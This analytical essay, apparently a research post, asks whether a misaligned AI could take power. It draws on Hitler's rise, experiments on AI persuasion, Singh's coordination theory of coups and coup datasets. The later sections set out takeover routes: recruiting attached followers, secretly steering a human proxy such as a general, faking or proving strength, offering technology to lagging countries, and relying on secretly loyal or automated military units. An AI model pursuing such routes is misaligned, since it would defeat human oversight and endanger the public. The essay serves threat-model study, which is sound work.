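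Hitler's campaign speeches made almost no difference. Most of the estimated effects were within one percent of eligible voters in either direction, and hardly any were distinguishable from zero. The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. President Hindenburg had restricted the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances. IFLScience's *Hitler's inflammatory campaign speeches weren't the deciding factor in Nazi Party rise* reports that he gained one to two percentage points in the places where he spoke, but he still lost the election.

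The study measures how much a visit by Hitler added locally to the effect of everything else the party was doing. It can't show how the Nazis would have done under a duller leader, and Selb and Munzert note that the speeches may have brought in money and new members, or made the party look energetic. Even so, their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Hitler won Germany over to Nazism by persuading the audiences at his speeches.

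The Nazi party's organisation seems to explain more of its rise than Hitler's speeches do. The party grew from roughly 100,000 members in 1928 to about 850,000 by January 1933, and it trained thousands of local speakers by correspondence course. Selb and Munzert cite research by Dieter Ohr on communities in Hesse where Hitler did not speak. The Nazi vote grew more in the communities that held more party events. This is only a correlation, and the party may have held more events where it was already gaining support. By 1932 the party's paramilitary wing, the SA, had over 400,000 men, about four times as many as the treaty-limited German army. In the 1930 election, Hitler's appearances seem to have lowered turnout by 2.4 percentage points without raising the Nazi vote. Selb and Munzert think violence against opponents around his rallies may explain the lower turnout.

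An AI that wanted to repeat this would need a good speaker, hundreds of thousands of people to pay dues, run branches and fight in the street, and a crisis that makes voters give up on the other parties. AI could plausibly do much of the clerical work of a mass party, but nobody knows whether it could produce the crisis.

### The bargain of January 1933

Hitler's campaigning did not make him chancellor. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Hitler as a Campaign Speaker (Summer 1932)*, the Nazis won 37.3% of the vote in July 1932, which made them the largest party but left them without a majority. Hindenburg refused to appoint Hitler that August. In November the party lost two million votes, and it was running short of money. Many observers thought it had missed its chance at power.

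Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, rescued it. Papen wanted revenge on his successor, Kurt von Schleicher, and the Nazis' mass support for a conservative government. In January 1933 he negotiated privately with Hitler and helped persuade Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor. The new cabinet contained only two other Nazis, and Papen, as vice-chancellor, assured his friends that the conservatives would be in control. Within two months Hitler had suspended civil liberties and obtained the power to make laws without parliament, and in June 1934 he had Schleicher murdered.

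Hitler gained office while his popularity was falling, by reaching an agreement with a handful of people who badly misjudged him. This suggests that a sceptical public might not be enough to keep a manipulative AI from power. But Hitler already had millions of voters and the SA, and without them he would have had nothing to offer Papen.

The episode also shows a risk in the plan to use proxies. Papen expected to use Hitler, who had a popular following, as his proxy. He lost control of him almost at once. Germany similarly helped Lenin travel home to Russia in 1917, and got the peace it wanted but no control over him. An AI that helped a dictator to power would face the same problem, because a dictator with a secret police no longer needs his sponsor, unless the AI itself controls the police. A politician or executive who uses a misaligned AI to gain an advantage, confident of being able to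 restrain it later, would also be in Papen's position.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also considers persuading only a few people. It calls the heads of AI companies the first and most obvious targets, because the industry selects for people who expect AI to turn out well and because people are biased towards what they helped to make. An AI that won over such a person could hide spyware in the code that the company's models write for customers and approach the company's hundreds of millions of users directly. Alex Kastner, a contributor to the AI Futures Project, has written a scenario in which a superintelligence brings the chief executive of an AI company to political power, partly by letting him take credit for the benefits of AI. An earlier version had a military coup instead. Kastner stresses that the executive "is not some random guy" and already has power and prestige.

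That makes the scenario more believable, but it abandons the original analogy. A chief executive with a fortune and influence over ministers does not start in obscurity, so the example of Hitler in 1919 does little to show what such a person could do.

### Measuring AI persuasion

Researchers can now test directly how well AI persuades. In most experiments, people rate their agreement with a statement, or their preference between candidates, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chat with an AI that argues for one side and rate their view again. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group, often people who chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic.

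In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations moved people about 2 to 3 points towards the AI's candidate, and that roughly a third of the shift remained a month later. It puts the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads. Similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland produced larger shifts, of around ten points, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature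 Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), so the effect does not depend on hiding the AI's purpose.

In the much larger *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. The average conversation lasted nine minutes and the average effect was 9.4 points. They estimated that combining every technique that helped could raise the effect to 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the factual claims in those most persuasive conversations were inaccurate. In the part of the study with a follow-up, between 36% and 42% of the effect lasted a month.

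Neither study shows whether a skilled human would have done better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 6,923 people as the audience. The human persuaders included 19 professional canvassers, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AIs shifted them by 4.6 points more. The debaters still lost after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders tested had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

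Evolution has therefore not kept humans ahead of AI at persuasion in text, at least between strangers. But the AIs seem to win by volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half, and an AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and held its messages to human length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This kind of persuasion is much closer to the work of a tireless policy adviser than to what Manson did, or what Hitler did in a beer hall, so it might be more of a concern for a minister who gets all of his briefings from an AI than for a crowd.

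People who fear AI manipulation often expect it to work by finding each person's emotional weak spots. Kastner, for example, imagines a superintelligence nudging individuals across the internet with messages fitted to their triggers. So far, tailoring messages has had little effect. In the *Science* study it added less than half a point on average, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But the models in the *Science* study knew only a few facts about each person, far fewer than an AI would know after talking to someone every day for a year.

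Language models also show signs of a weakness that would matter in a negotiation like Papen's. In one experiment in *Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind*, the models had to persuade a perfectly rational bot. They did very well when told what the bot knew and wanted, but worse than chance when they had to find out for themselves. Humans did moderately well in both conditions. When the target was a real person, however, the models beat human persuaders in both conditions. They evidently did not need to work out what people knew and wanted to change their minds, although a politician assembling a coalition from rivals who hide their aims probably does.

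### From a few points to a follower

A shift of ten points on a hundred-point scale may mean that everyone has become slightly warmer towards a policy, rather than that one person in ten has converted. Sometimes the change is larger. In the contest with human experts, 48% of the people who had opposed the AI's position ended up on its side, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. But these were opinions on British policy questions, which are central to few people's lives.

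The effects also fade. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Actions are a better guide than opinions to whether someone might become a follower. In the same project, the AI and professional canvassers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the AI raised an extra 21 pence per person and the canvassers about 7 pence. Four and a half months later, when people received another £1, neither conversation had any detectable effect on what they gave.

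In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to an AI made people more likely to sign petitions, using 14,779 participants. They counted only those who went to a separate website and signed with their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not already supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who had.

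That last result is the most relevant to a would-be dictator, because successful movements seldom need to convert their enemies if they can get sympathisers to act. Current AI seems good at this when the action takes only a minute and an email address. But the SA men of 1932 gave up their evenings and risked beatings for years. No experiment has tested whether an AI could inspire that sort of commitment, and one that tried would probably be refused ethics approval.

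Repetition might close part of the gap. Hitler's followers heard him repeatedly, and people who use chatbots may talk to them daily. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset for studying how persuasion develops over time, in which people discussed the same topic with the same model over four weeks. If each conversation renewed the effect of the last, an AI with a large regular audience could sustain changes of opinion that would fade after a single chat. But people would have to keep listening, and the researchers paid participants to do so in these experiments.

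### People who love their chatbots

A few people are already attached to an AI in a way that no survey experiment could produce. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites people with so-called AI psychosis as proof that existing AIs can "hack" humans. Through long conversations with a chatbot, these people come to believe that they have made a historic discovery or awakened a conscious being, and some wreck their lives for no gain. The post argues that if today's models can do this by accident, a superintelligence could recruit vast numbers of followers on purpose.

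OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or over half a million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15%, or over a million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The estimates don't show how many would have been unwell without a chatbot.

In August 2025 OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT, and many users reacted as if they had lost a friend. Their complaints led the company to restore it for paying customers within days. This is probably the nearest thing yet to a human faction acting on behalf of an AI, and as far as anyone knows the model did nothing to organise it. But OpenAI withdrew the model again about six months later, in February 2026, despite more protests.

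A chatbot may not be able to direct someone who breaks down after talking to it. In the discussion of *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, its author argues that triggering psychosis is a different class of problem from superhuman persuasion, even if AI does it far more effectively than anything before. A recruiter needs people who follow instructions, keep secrets and turn up on time. Delusions tend to make people worse at all three, and they alarm the person's family.

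People who are strongly attached to an AI but not psychotic would be more useful to it. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines a likeable but not especially clever AI to which several talented people become attached. It introduces them to each other, and they start improving it or discrediting its opponents on their own initiative. The commenter thinks five slightly above-average people with different skills, who trust each other because they all trust the AI, would be "a force to be reckoned with". But the commenter doubts that such recruits are easy to find now. Most of the people the commenter had seen declare their love for a chatbot were older, and about four in five were women. The engineers and security experts an AI would want are mostly young men, who seemed surprisingly resistant. This is one person's impression of who posts online, and a model with a different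 manner might attract different people. A movement also doesn't have to start large. The party that Hitler joined in 1919 had only a few dozen members.

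## Why do armed forces go along with a coup, and what would make them side with an AI?

Anyone who tries to take over a state eventually has to deal with its soldiers and police. In Munich in 1923, the police fired on Hitler's column and his coup attempt collapsed. In Petrograd in 1917, most of the garrison stayed in its barracks and the Bolsheviks won. An AI would probably have to deal with soldiers and police too, so it matters why they sometimes accept a seizure of power that few of them asked for.

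In his influential book *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, argues that a military coup is a coordination game, a situation in which each party does best by doing what it expects the others to do. Soldiers mostly join the side they think will win, which is the side they expect other soldiers to join.

### Battles, elections and coordination

Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, describes two older views of coups, as small battles or as rough elections, and Singh's objections to both. In the battle view, which Orbach associates with Edward Luttwak's handbook on coups, the side with better tactics and more strength wins. Singh replies that both sides avoid all-out fighting because they belong to the same nation and hope to govern it afterwards, and that a side usually surrenders or flees when it sees it is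 starting to lose. In the election view, the side that convinces more officers of its cause wins. But most of the officers Singh interviewed told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they had backed.

In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh says that officers try to guess what other officers will do because they don't want to end up on the losing side. They are also afraid of starting a civil war. The Spanish Civil War began with a coup in 1936 that neither succeeded nor failed, and Singh says the possibility of this happening again haunts military officers. Some say they backed the side that seemed to be winning, even though they preferred the other, because they thought stability mattered more.

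Plotters therefore try to make their victory look settled before it is. Singh calls this "making a fact". *Seizing Power* (Sutton, 2016), a review of Singh's book, describes it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. If enough officers believe this, they change sides too, which makes the claim true.

This explains why plotters often head for the radio station. A broadcast creates common knowledge, because every officer who hears it knows the others are hearing it too. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh contrasts this with Twitter, which spreads information quickly but privately. He adds that a parliament building has no tactical value in a coup, but holding it shows who is in charge. The theory also explains why most coups involve little bloodshed. Strong plotters don't need to shoot many people,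 so heavy fighting is usually a sign that the plotters are weak.

### Singh's evidence

Singh's dataset covers 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. Singh's definition, quoted in Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016), is close to Powell and Thyne's but requires that some part of the military, police or security forces take part and that the new government be substantively different. Over those fifty years, at least one attempt took place in 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 76% in North Africa and the Middle East, 67% in Latin America and 50% in Asia.

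Singh also spent 300 hours interviewing participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana. According to Good Authority, a political science website, the book closely examines seven Ghanaian attempts between 1967 and 1981, including coups by senior officers, the middle ranks and ordinary soldiers.

In the statistics, coups succeeded more often when the plotters held higher rank and when earlier coups in the same country had succeeded. Singh thinks both factors work by shaping expectations. People are more likely to believe a general who says the army is behind him, and more likely to expect a coup to succeed where the last one did.

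Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016) quotes Singh's conclusion that coup attempts are no more likely to fail when the public opposes them. He also found that plotters spent very little time considering the public's reaction because they generally assumed people would support them.

Singh's last case is the Soviet coup of August 1991, which failed although the battle view implies it should have succeeded. The plotters included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, and they had tanks in Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, president of the Soviet Union's Russian republic, had far fewer armed supporters. But the plotters never silenced him, and his side spread word that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. Orbach, summarising Singh, calls this a campaign of misinformation. The plotters came to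 doubt that their troops would obey them, called off the attack on the parliament building at the last moment, and soon gave up.

### What reviewers dispute

Sutton finds the case studies convincing but the statistics less so, because they rest on only two correlations, and both have other explanations. A general may succeed more often than a captain simply because he commands more soldiers. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz also doubts the other correlation, because officers can blame earlier failures on earlier plotters if a new and respected leader launches a coup.

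Rabinowitz also disputes two of the Ghanaian cases. In 1967 a lieutenant with about 120 men took the radio station, and Singh says the resulting confusion almost brought down the government. But the attempt ended when loyal middle-ranking officers arrested the plotters, which suggests to Rabinowitz that loyalty outweighed messaging. The other case, from 1975, was a purge by a ruler already in power, which Powell and Thyne would not have counted as a coup either.

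The interviews may not reveal people's real motives, a weakness Singh partly acknowledges. In the *Democracy Paradox* interview, he says that some plotters convincingly told him they had acted because an elected leader had become less democratic, but he later learned they had begun plotting years earlier. He concluded that he could not reliably establish people's motives. The same doubt should apply to officers who say they joined the winning side to prevent bloodshed, since that is a more flattering reason than wanting to keep their jobs.

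In the Turkish coup attempt of 2016, soldiers seized the state broadcaster and announced that they had taken over. Orbach and Rabinowitz both count this against Singh's theory, because the plotters seemed to follow it and still lost. Singh told *On the Media* that they had done it badly. They left CNN Türk on the air long enough for President Erdoğan to appear on it, and had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement. A general who shows his face risks everything if he loses, so viewers infer that he expects to win. Singh's reply is reasonable, but his theory is hard to test if any failed broadcast can be explained as a badly done one.

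Orbach's more serious objection is that Singh's sample, which starts in 1950 and so has few European, Chinese or Japanese coups, hides how much ideology can matter. On 20 July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and overthrow his government. Both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while he was alive, so the attempt collapsed once it was clear that he had survived. In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied the centre of Tokyo. Some undecided officers seemed ready to join them until the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered it to put the rebellion down.

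These cases refute the claim that ideology doesn't matter, but they fit the idea of a coordination game quite well. A German officer who privately despised Hitler still had to consider how many of his men did not. Shared beliefs affect whom people expect others to obey, so they limit which claims of victory people will believe. Anderson makes a related point about legitimacy, that a country used to frequent bloodless coups needs a different analysis from one where a coup is a complete break with the past.

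Civilians can affect expectations too. In the formal model in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, protests give members of the elite a public signal that helps them coordinate a coup. Plotters are also more likely to succeed if they capture the sitting leader, according to *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, which uses data on coups from 1950 to 2017. That may be partly because a captured leader can't go on television the way Erdoğan did.

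The evidence strongly supports a modest version of Singh's theory, that soldiers' expectations about each other can outweigh both firepower and private opinion, but it doesn't show that they always do. The theory is also mainly about who wins once a coup has begun, rather than why anyone starts one.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how expectations can decide the result. Suppose that a military unit must either join a coup or stay loyal to the government. The letters in this table stand for what it gains or loses:

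| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unit joins | gains *a* | loses *c* |
| Unit stays loyal | loses *d* | gains *b* |

Let *p* be the unit's estimate of the probability that the coup will succeed. On average, joining is worth *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*, and staying loyal is worth (1 − *p*)*b* − *pd*. Joining is better when

*p* > (*b* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*).

Suppose *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *c* = 5 and *d* = 2, where *c* is the largest because governments tend to punish failed plotters harshly. The threshold is then 6/10, so the unit joins if it thinks the coup has more than a 60% chance of succeeding.

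Suppose every unit in the army has these payoffs. If they all expect the coup to fail, each stays loyal, since joining would lose 5 and loyalty gains 1. The coup then fails, as they expected. If they all expect it to succeed, each joins, since joining gains 2 and loyalty would lose 2, and the coup succeeds. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning no unit could do better by changing only its own choice. The two cases have the same soldiers, weapons and opinions, and differ only in what the units expect.

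Singh's own analysis uses a game called the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. This game can represent officers who want different rulers but would all rather be on the same side. In the simpler version here, a unit that likes the plotters has a higher *a*. With *a* = 6, its threshold falls to about 43%, so it would join earlier than the others, and seeing it join might persuade them.

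### How a minority can win

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, relies on Singh to explain how coups work. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast episode from August 2025, the host, Daniel Filan, asks how a third of an army could beat the other two thirds. Davidson answers that it couldn't if the two thirds all knew they were on the same side. But soldiers who dislike a coup may not know how many others dislike it, and asking is dangerous. Even a tenth of the army might then win if it took the important buildings, kept the key commanders quiet and announced that the army was behind it, because the lack of objections would look like agreement.

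Davidson describes a tactic from Singh's book in which plotters gather the senior commanders and announce that everyone present has already agreed to the coup. Some commanders may have supported it and others may have been noncommittal, but if nobody objects, each leaves thinking that the rest support it.

The worked example shows how much a signal like this could matter. Suppose a unit at first thinks there is a 20% chance that most of the army supports the coup, in which case it will succeed. Then it hears the plotters broadcast for several hours without anyone contradicting them. If plotters with broad support could manage that 90% of the time, and plotters without it only 10% of the time, the unit should raise its estimate to

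(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

That is above the threshold of 0.6, so the unit joins. But the broadcast persuades people only if it is hard for a weak faction to make. If a weak faction could make it half the time, the estimate would rise to only 0.31, and the unit would stay loyal.

Governments can use signals too. When Spanish officers attempted a coup in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in his military uniform to oppose it, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating the coup. Little's (2017) *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* presents a model in which surviving one attempt makes it common knowledge that a government is fairly strong. Officers may then never rebel again, however unhappy they become, because none of them expects the others to.

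Davidson also describes a case in which nobody has to change sides. Filan suggested that AI systems as diverse as people would be harder to use for a coup. Davidson replied that it would be enough if 10% of them were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The plotter would then face no armed opposition, whatever the 90% thought about who would win. Doing nothing helps whoever moves first, though it may look like the cautious choice for a machine that isn't sure who the lawful government is.

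### A rallying point for the discontented

In his interview with Patel, Carl Shulman described the conquistadors as a "Schelling point", or focal point. His account is also about coordination, but among whole peoples rather than units of one army. A people that rebelled alone against the Aztecs could expect to lose. The Spaniards' local victories gave the discontented a reason to think an uprising might work.

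In the worked example's terms, those victories raised *p*. Resentment also lowered *b*, the value of staying loyal to a surviving government. If staying loyal means another year of paying tribute, so that *b* is −1 instead of 1, the threshold falls from 60% to 50%. An AI would therefore find allies most easily among people who already dislike the existing order.

For Shulman, the modern equivalents are countries that have fallen behind in AI. He imagined a misaligned AI that had escaped its developer's control and offered such a country advanced technology in exchange for workers and server farms. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman conceded that trust would be a problem, but said that the AI could provide some things with immediate benefits that were easy to check. It could also point out that if one country refused, another might accept, and it could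 combine its offers with threats against countries or individual leaders.

This is only partly a coordination game. An officer wants to join a coup only if enough others will, but a country that is losing an arms race might want the AI's help even if no other country took it. Shulman compares the distrust between great powers to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly although both would be better off cooperating. So the AI might find its first ally without convincing anyone that it was going to win. Shulman adds that an AI able to make its allies much stronger would need fewer of them. One well-placed government might be enough, whereas the Spaniards needed tens of thousands of warriors.

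### What an AI would need

An AI that wanted human soldiers to join it would have to make joining look like the safer choice. The worked example gives a rough idea of what would help and what would hurt:

| Change from the original example | Threshold for joining |
|---|---|
| No change | 60% |
| Unit expects no reward for joining (*a* = 0) | 75% |
| Unit expects to suffer as much if it joins as if it resists (*a* = −2) | 100% |
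| Helping a failed AI brings much harsher punishment (*c* = 20) | 84% |
| Unit can help without risk of punishment (*c* = 0) | 20% |
| AI would punish resisters severely but spare those who join (*d* = 10) | 33% |

The AI would first need a recognisable identity. The Turkish plotters had trouble convincing people partly because nobody knew who they were. An AI could have more trouble, because it may run as thousands of copies and anyone with a similar model could impersonate it. A soldier who received an offer would have to wonder whether it came from the AI, a prankster or the government testing his loyalty. If he can't tell, neither can the soldiers he would be relying on, so *p* stays low.

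The AI would also need to send credible signals of strength, which affect *p*. A general who announces a coup on television is believable because he may hang if it fails. An AI with backup copies risks much less, so its confidence is weaker evidence of strength. Soldiers would also learn almost nothing from a broadcast in which every general declares support if they knew that the AI could fake it convincingly. In the earlier calculation, a signal that a weak claimant can produce as easily as a strong one leaves the estimate at 20%. The AI would have to do things that are hard to fake, such as disabling a weapon after announcing that it would. That would show what it could do, but not who else supported it.

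Promises to those who join and fear of what the AI will do after it wins both affect *a*. A human junta needs officers, tax collectors and engineers for as long as it rules, so people who help it have some reason to expect good treatment. An AI might need them only until it had robots. Under the threshold formula, joining can be worthwhile only if *a* + *d* is greater than zero, which means that the winner must treat people who joined better than people who resisted. A soldier who expects the AI to eventually dispose of everyone has no reason to join it, even if he is certain it will win.

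Threats have the same limitation. A severe threat raises *d* and makes joining more attractive, but only if the soldier believes surrender will save him. Capozza (2026) notes in *When Coups Win* that a reputation for savagery similarly helps human plotters only until officers decide the junta is not worth joining.

Shulman thinks an AI could argue that keeping humanity alive would require little of it, and that it had no quarrel with anyone who cooperated. That might be true, but he says people would find it difficult to know. The conquest of Mexico gives them reason for doubt, since the Spaniards subjugated their allies as well. The AI could build trust by keeping small promises first, but an AI that planned to break the large promise later would have the same reason to keep the small ones.

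The penalty for joining a failed attempt, *c*, could be higher or lower with an AI than in an ordinary coup. People would probably regard helping an AI against humanity as worse than ordinary treason. But someone who moves equipment for what looks like a normal client may not know that he is helping an AI. He isn't choosing sides, so the AI doesn't need to be focal for him.

### Why distrust might break the mechanism

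Singh's officers could back a ruler they disliked because they expected life under him to be much the same. The country would have a new president, but the army would stay together and officers who had avoided attention would keep their jobs. If soldiers don't expect the same under an AI, joining the likely winner no longer offers the stability that made it attractive.

Soldiers might also be less reluctant to fight an AI. Sutton points out that Singh's theory depends on both sides caring more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their own politics. Soldiers hate firing on their fellow soldiers, but few would feel the same about a data centre. An AI would therefore benefit from having humans visibly on its side, even if they added nothing to its strength, because resisting it would then mean killing people. Officers also told Singh that they were unwilling to sacrifice their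 men to a lost cause, which would still be a reason to give in if the AI seemed certain to win.

Distrust also reinforces itself, because a soldier who believes the AI's promises might assume that nobody else does and so expect the coup to fail. The widespread belief that humans should govern themselves could work like the German army's devotion to Hitler in 1944, which constrained even officers who did not share it. No country has a history of successful AI coups that would lead soldiers to expect one to succeed.

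The obvious way for an AI to avoid these problems is to use a human proxy. If a general announces a coup that an AI has secretly planned, soldiers only have to judge whether other soldiers will follow him. He is an identifiable person with a rank and something to lose, and his promises are as believable as any other plotter's. Singh's theory then applies almost unchanged, with the AI as a very capable adviser. The AI would still have to keep control of the general afterwards, which Papen failed to do with Hitler.

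So Singh's theory gives little support to the idea that armies would rally to an openly non-human claimant, but much more to the idea that they might rally to a person without knowing that an AI was behind him. Distrust of the AI could also fail to keep people from siding with it if they trusted each other even less, as in Shulman's story about rival powers.

### When the armed units are machines

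All of this assumes that the soldiers are human. A robot soldier has no pension to lose and no relatives in the crowd it is ordered to shoot. Unless its software makes it weigh such things, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* don't affect what it does. Its actions depend on whose orders it follows and whether anyone has tampered with it.

Davidson thinks this would remove one of the main protections against coups in a country like the United States. American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect other soldiers to oppose it too, so a president who wanted their help with a coup would probably not get it. But it might currently be legal to program military robots simply to obey the president. Davidson does not think the writers of the Constitution would have approved, but they did not plan for a robot army.

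Automation could also give weapons makers more power. Davidson knows of no case of an arms manufacturer using its own products to stage a coup. He suggests this is because the weapons need soldiers to operate them, and because armies buy from several companies, which would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers. If a single AI project designed all the military systems, companies would not need to conspire either, and one hidden flaw or loyalty could affect the whole force.

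Davidson points out that an AI takeover could follow from the same arrangement, if the AI that a president used for a coup were secretly misaligned. Shulman's version doesn't require a president with bad intentions. Countries race to build automated militaries, AI systems help write the software, and the machines eventually disobey an order. Capturing a radio station would then serve no purpose, because there would be no wavering battalions to persuade.

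Militaries have not reached that point, though some are moving towards it. Palladium's *War by Other Means* describes a Ukrainian assault that captured Russian positions with no Ukrainians on the battlefield. Soldiers piloted the ground vehicles and drones from elsewhere, so they could still have refused to take part. The ability to refuse may matter less when AI makes more of the decisions. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that in several recent conflicts AI has cut the time needed to review and authorise a strike from about a day to roughly 20 seconds. A person can still refuse in that time, but has very little chance to find a reason to.

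For some time, armies will probably contain both soldiers and autonomous machines, and the coordination game will still matter for the soldiers. Suppose a tenth of the force is automated and certain to fight for the plotters. Nobody can persuade these units to change sides, and they won't desert if the attempt starts to fail. Their presence would raise every human unit's estimate of *p*, and the plotters would not need to bluff about having that tenth on their side. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

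Automated units might also face a coordination game among themselves. In Shulman's scenario, all the AI systems move at the same time, so none of them stops the others. If they came from different developers, each might have to guess whether the rest would act, much as officers do, with retraining or deletion as the penalty for guessing wrong. Shulman suggests that AIs may not care much about losing individual copies, since training constantly creates and destroys them. That would lower *c* and make them more willing to act than human officers. Copies of a single model might hardly need to guess, because each could expect the others to reach the same decision.

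Reliable automated units could protect a government in the same way. If a tenth of the force were certain to fight for the lawful government, soldiers would have good reason to expect a coup to fail. But the units would have to actively defend the government. If they only refused to take part in anything unlawful, they would be like Davidson's passive 90%, and a small force willing to act could still win.

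## Do coup-makers succeed because they are already insiders?

Singh found that higher-ranking plotters succeed more often. People who seize states usually hold a rank that others habitually obey. They know which colleagues are unhappy because they have served with them for years, and they know how to present a coup as rescuing the constitution. Critics of the coup analogy can object that an AI has no such social position, so past coups are a poor guide to what it could do.

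### Coups from above and from below

Political scientists have measured how much a coup leader's position matters. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) covers 477 attempts by military officers to overthrow a government between 1950 and 2017. It separates attempts led by "elite officers" from those led by "combat officers". Elite officers already belonged to the political elite, for instance as defence minister, chief of staff or member of a ruling junta. All other leaders count as combat officers, including generals with no share in political power.

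| Leaders | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76.4% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29.0% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48.0% |

Insiders succeeded more than two and a half times as often as outsiders. Egypt had a coup of each kind. The 1952 coup, led by Colonel Nasser with the support of a general, Naguib, counts as a combat officers' coup because neither man belonged to the ruling elite. When Nasser pushed Naguib aside in 1954, he was still a colonel, but it counts as an elite coup because he now sat on the junta.

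The identity of the plotters also accounts for most of the difference between regions. Applying the two success rates to each region's mix of plotters predicts 82 successes in sub-Saharan Africa, 70 in the Americas, 36 in the Middle East and North Africa, and 34 in Asia. The real numbers were 83, 71, 36 and 35. (The method does badly for Europe, where it predicts 7 and there were 4, but Europe had only 15 attempts.)

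Why insiders do so well is less clear. Albrecht and colleagues think their figures support Singh's view that senior officers are better at coordinating and at making a coup look as if it has already succeeded. Orbach gives an example from Japan in the early 1930s, where a society of mid-ranking officers planned to massacre the country's political leaders with naval bombers and poison gas, but gave up when senior generals withdrew their support or seemed ready to resist. The junior officers who occupied central Tokyo in 1936 had already assassinated several leaders, yet they became almost paralysed whenever they met a senior officer.

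But senior officers also command more troops and usually attempt something easier. Albrecht and colleagues describe a coup from above as a quarrel within the ruling group, and the group tends to survive under different leaders. Combat officers challenge the whole group, so more people have a reason to resist them. Senior officers can probably also choose their moment better, since they attend the meetings where a president's weakness becomes obvious. Some of the 47-point gap must come from these differences, though nobody knows how much.

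An AI takeover would be a bigger task than either kind of coup, so we should not assume that an AI with a defence minister's access to information would succeed as often as defence ministers who attempt coups.

Still, officers outside the political elite have carried out 83 successful coups, more than a third of the total, and have made 36 of the 54 attempts since 2000. Plotters can therefore overcome the handicap of lacking a political position.

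They were still officers, with uniforms and usually with troops. Powell and Thyne also exclude attempts by people outside the state apparatus, so the claim that coup-makers are insiders is partly true by definition. Coup datasets can't show how a complete outsider would do. That evidence has to come from cases like the Bolsheviks, or Hitler's failed putsch in 1923.

### Is an AI an outsider?

By most of the usual standards, an AI is an outsider. It holds no office and has no body, no family and no old classmates in the officer corps. People can easily imagine a colonel becoming president because it has happened many times, but no country has a constitution, religion or tradition under which a computer program could claim to be the rightful ruler.

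Insiders usually have both authority, meaning that people follow their orders because of the post they hold, and access, meaning that they can see the documents, draft the orders, and run the payroll and communications. A chief of staff has both, so the coup data can't show which matters more. An AI could have a great deal of access without any authority.

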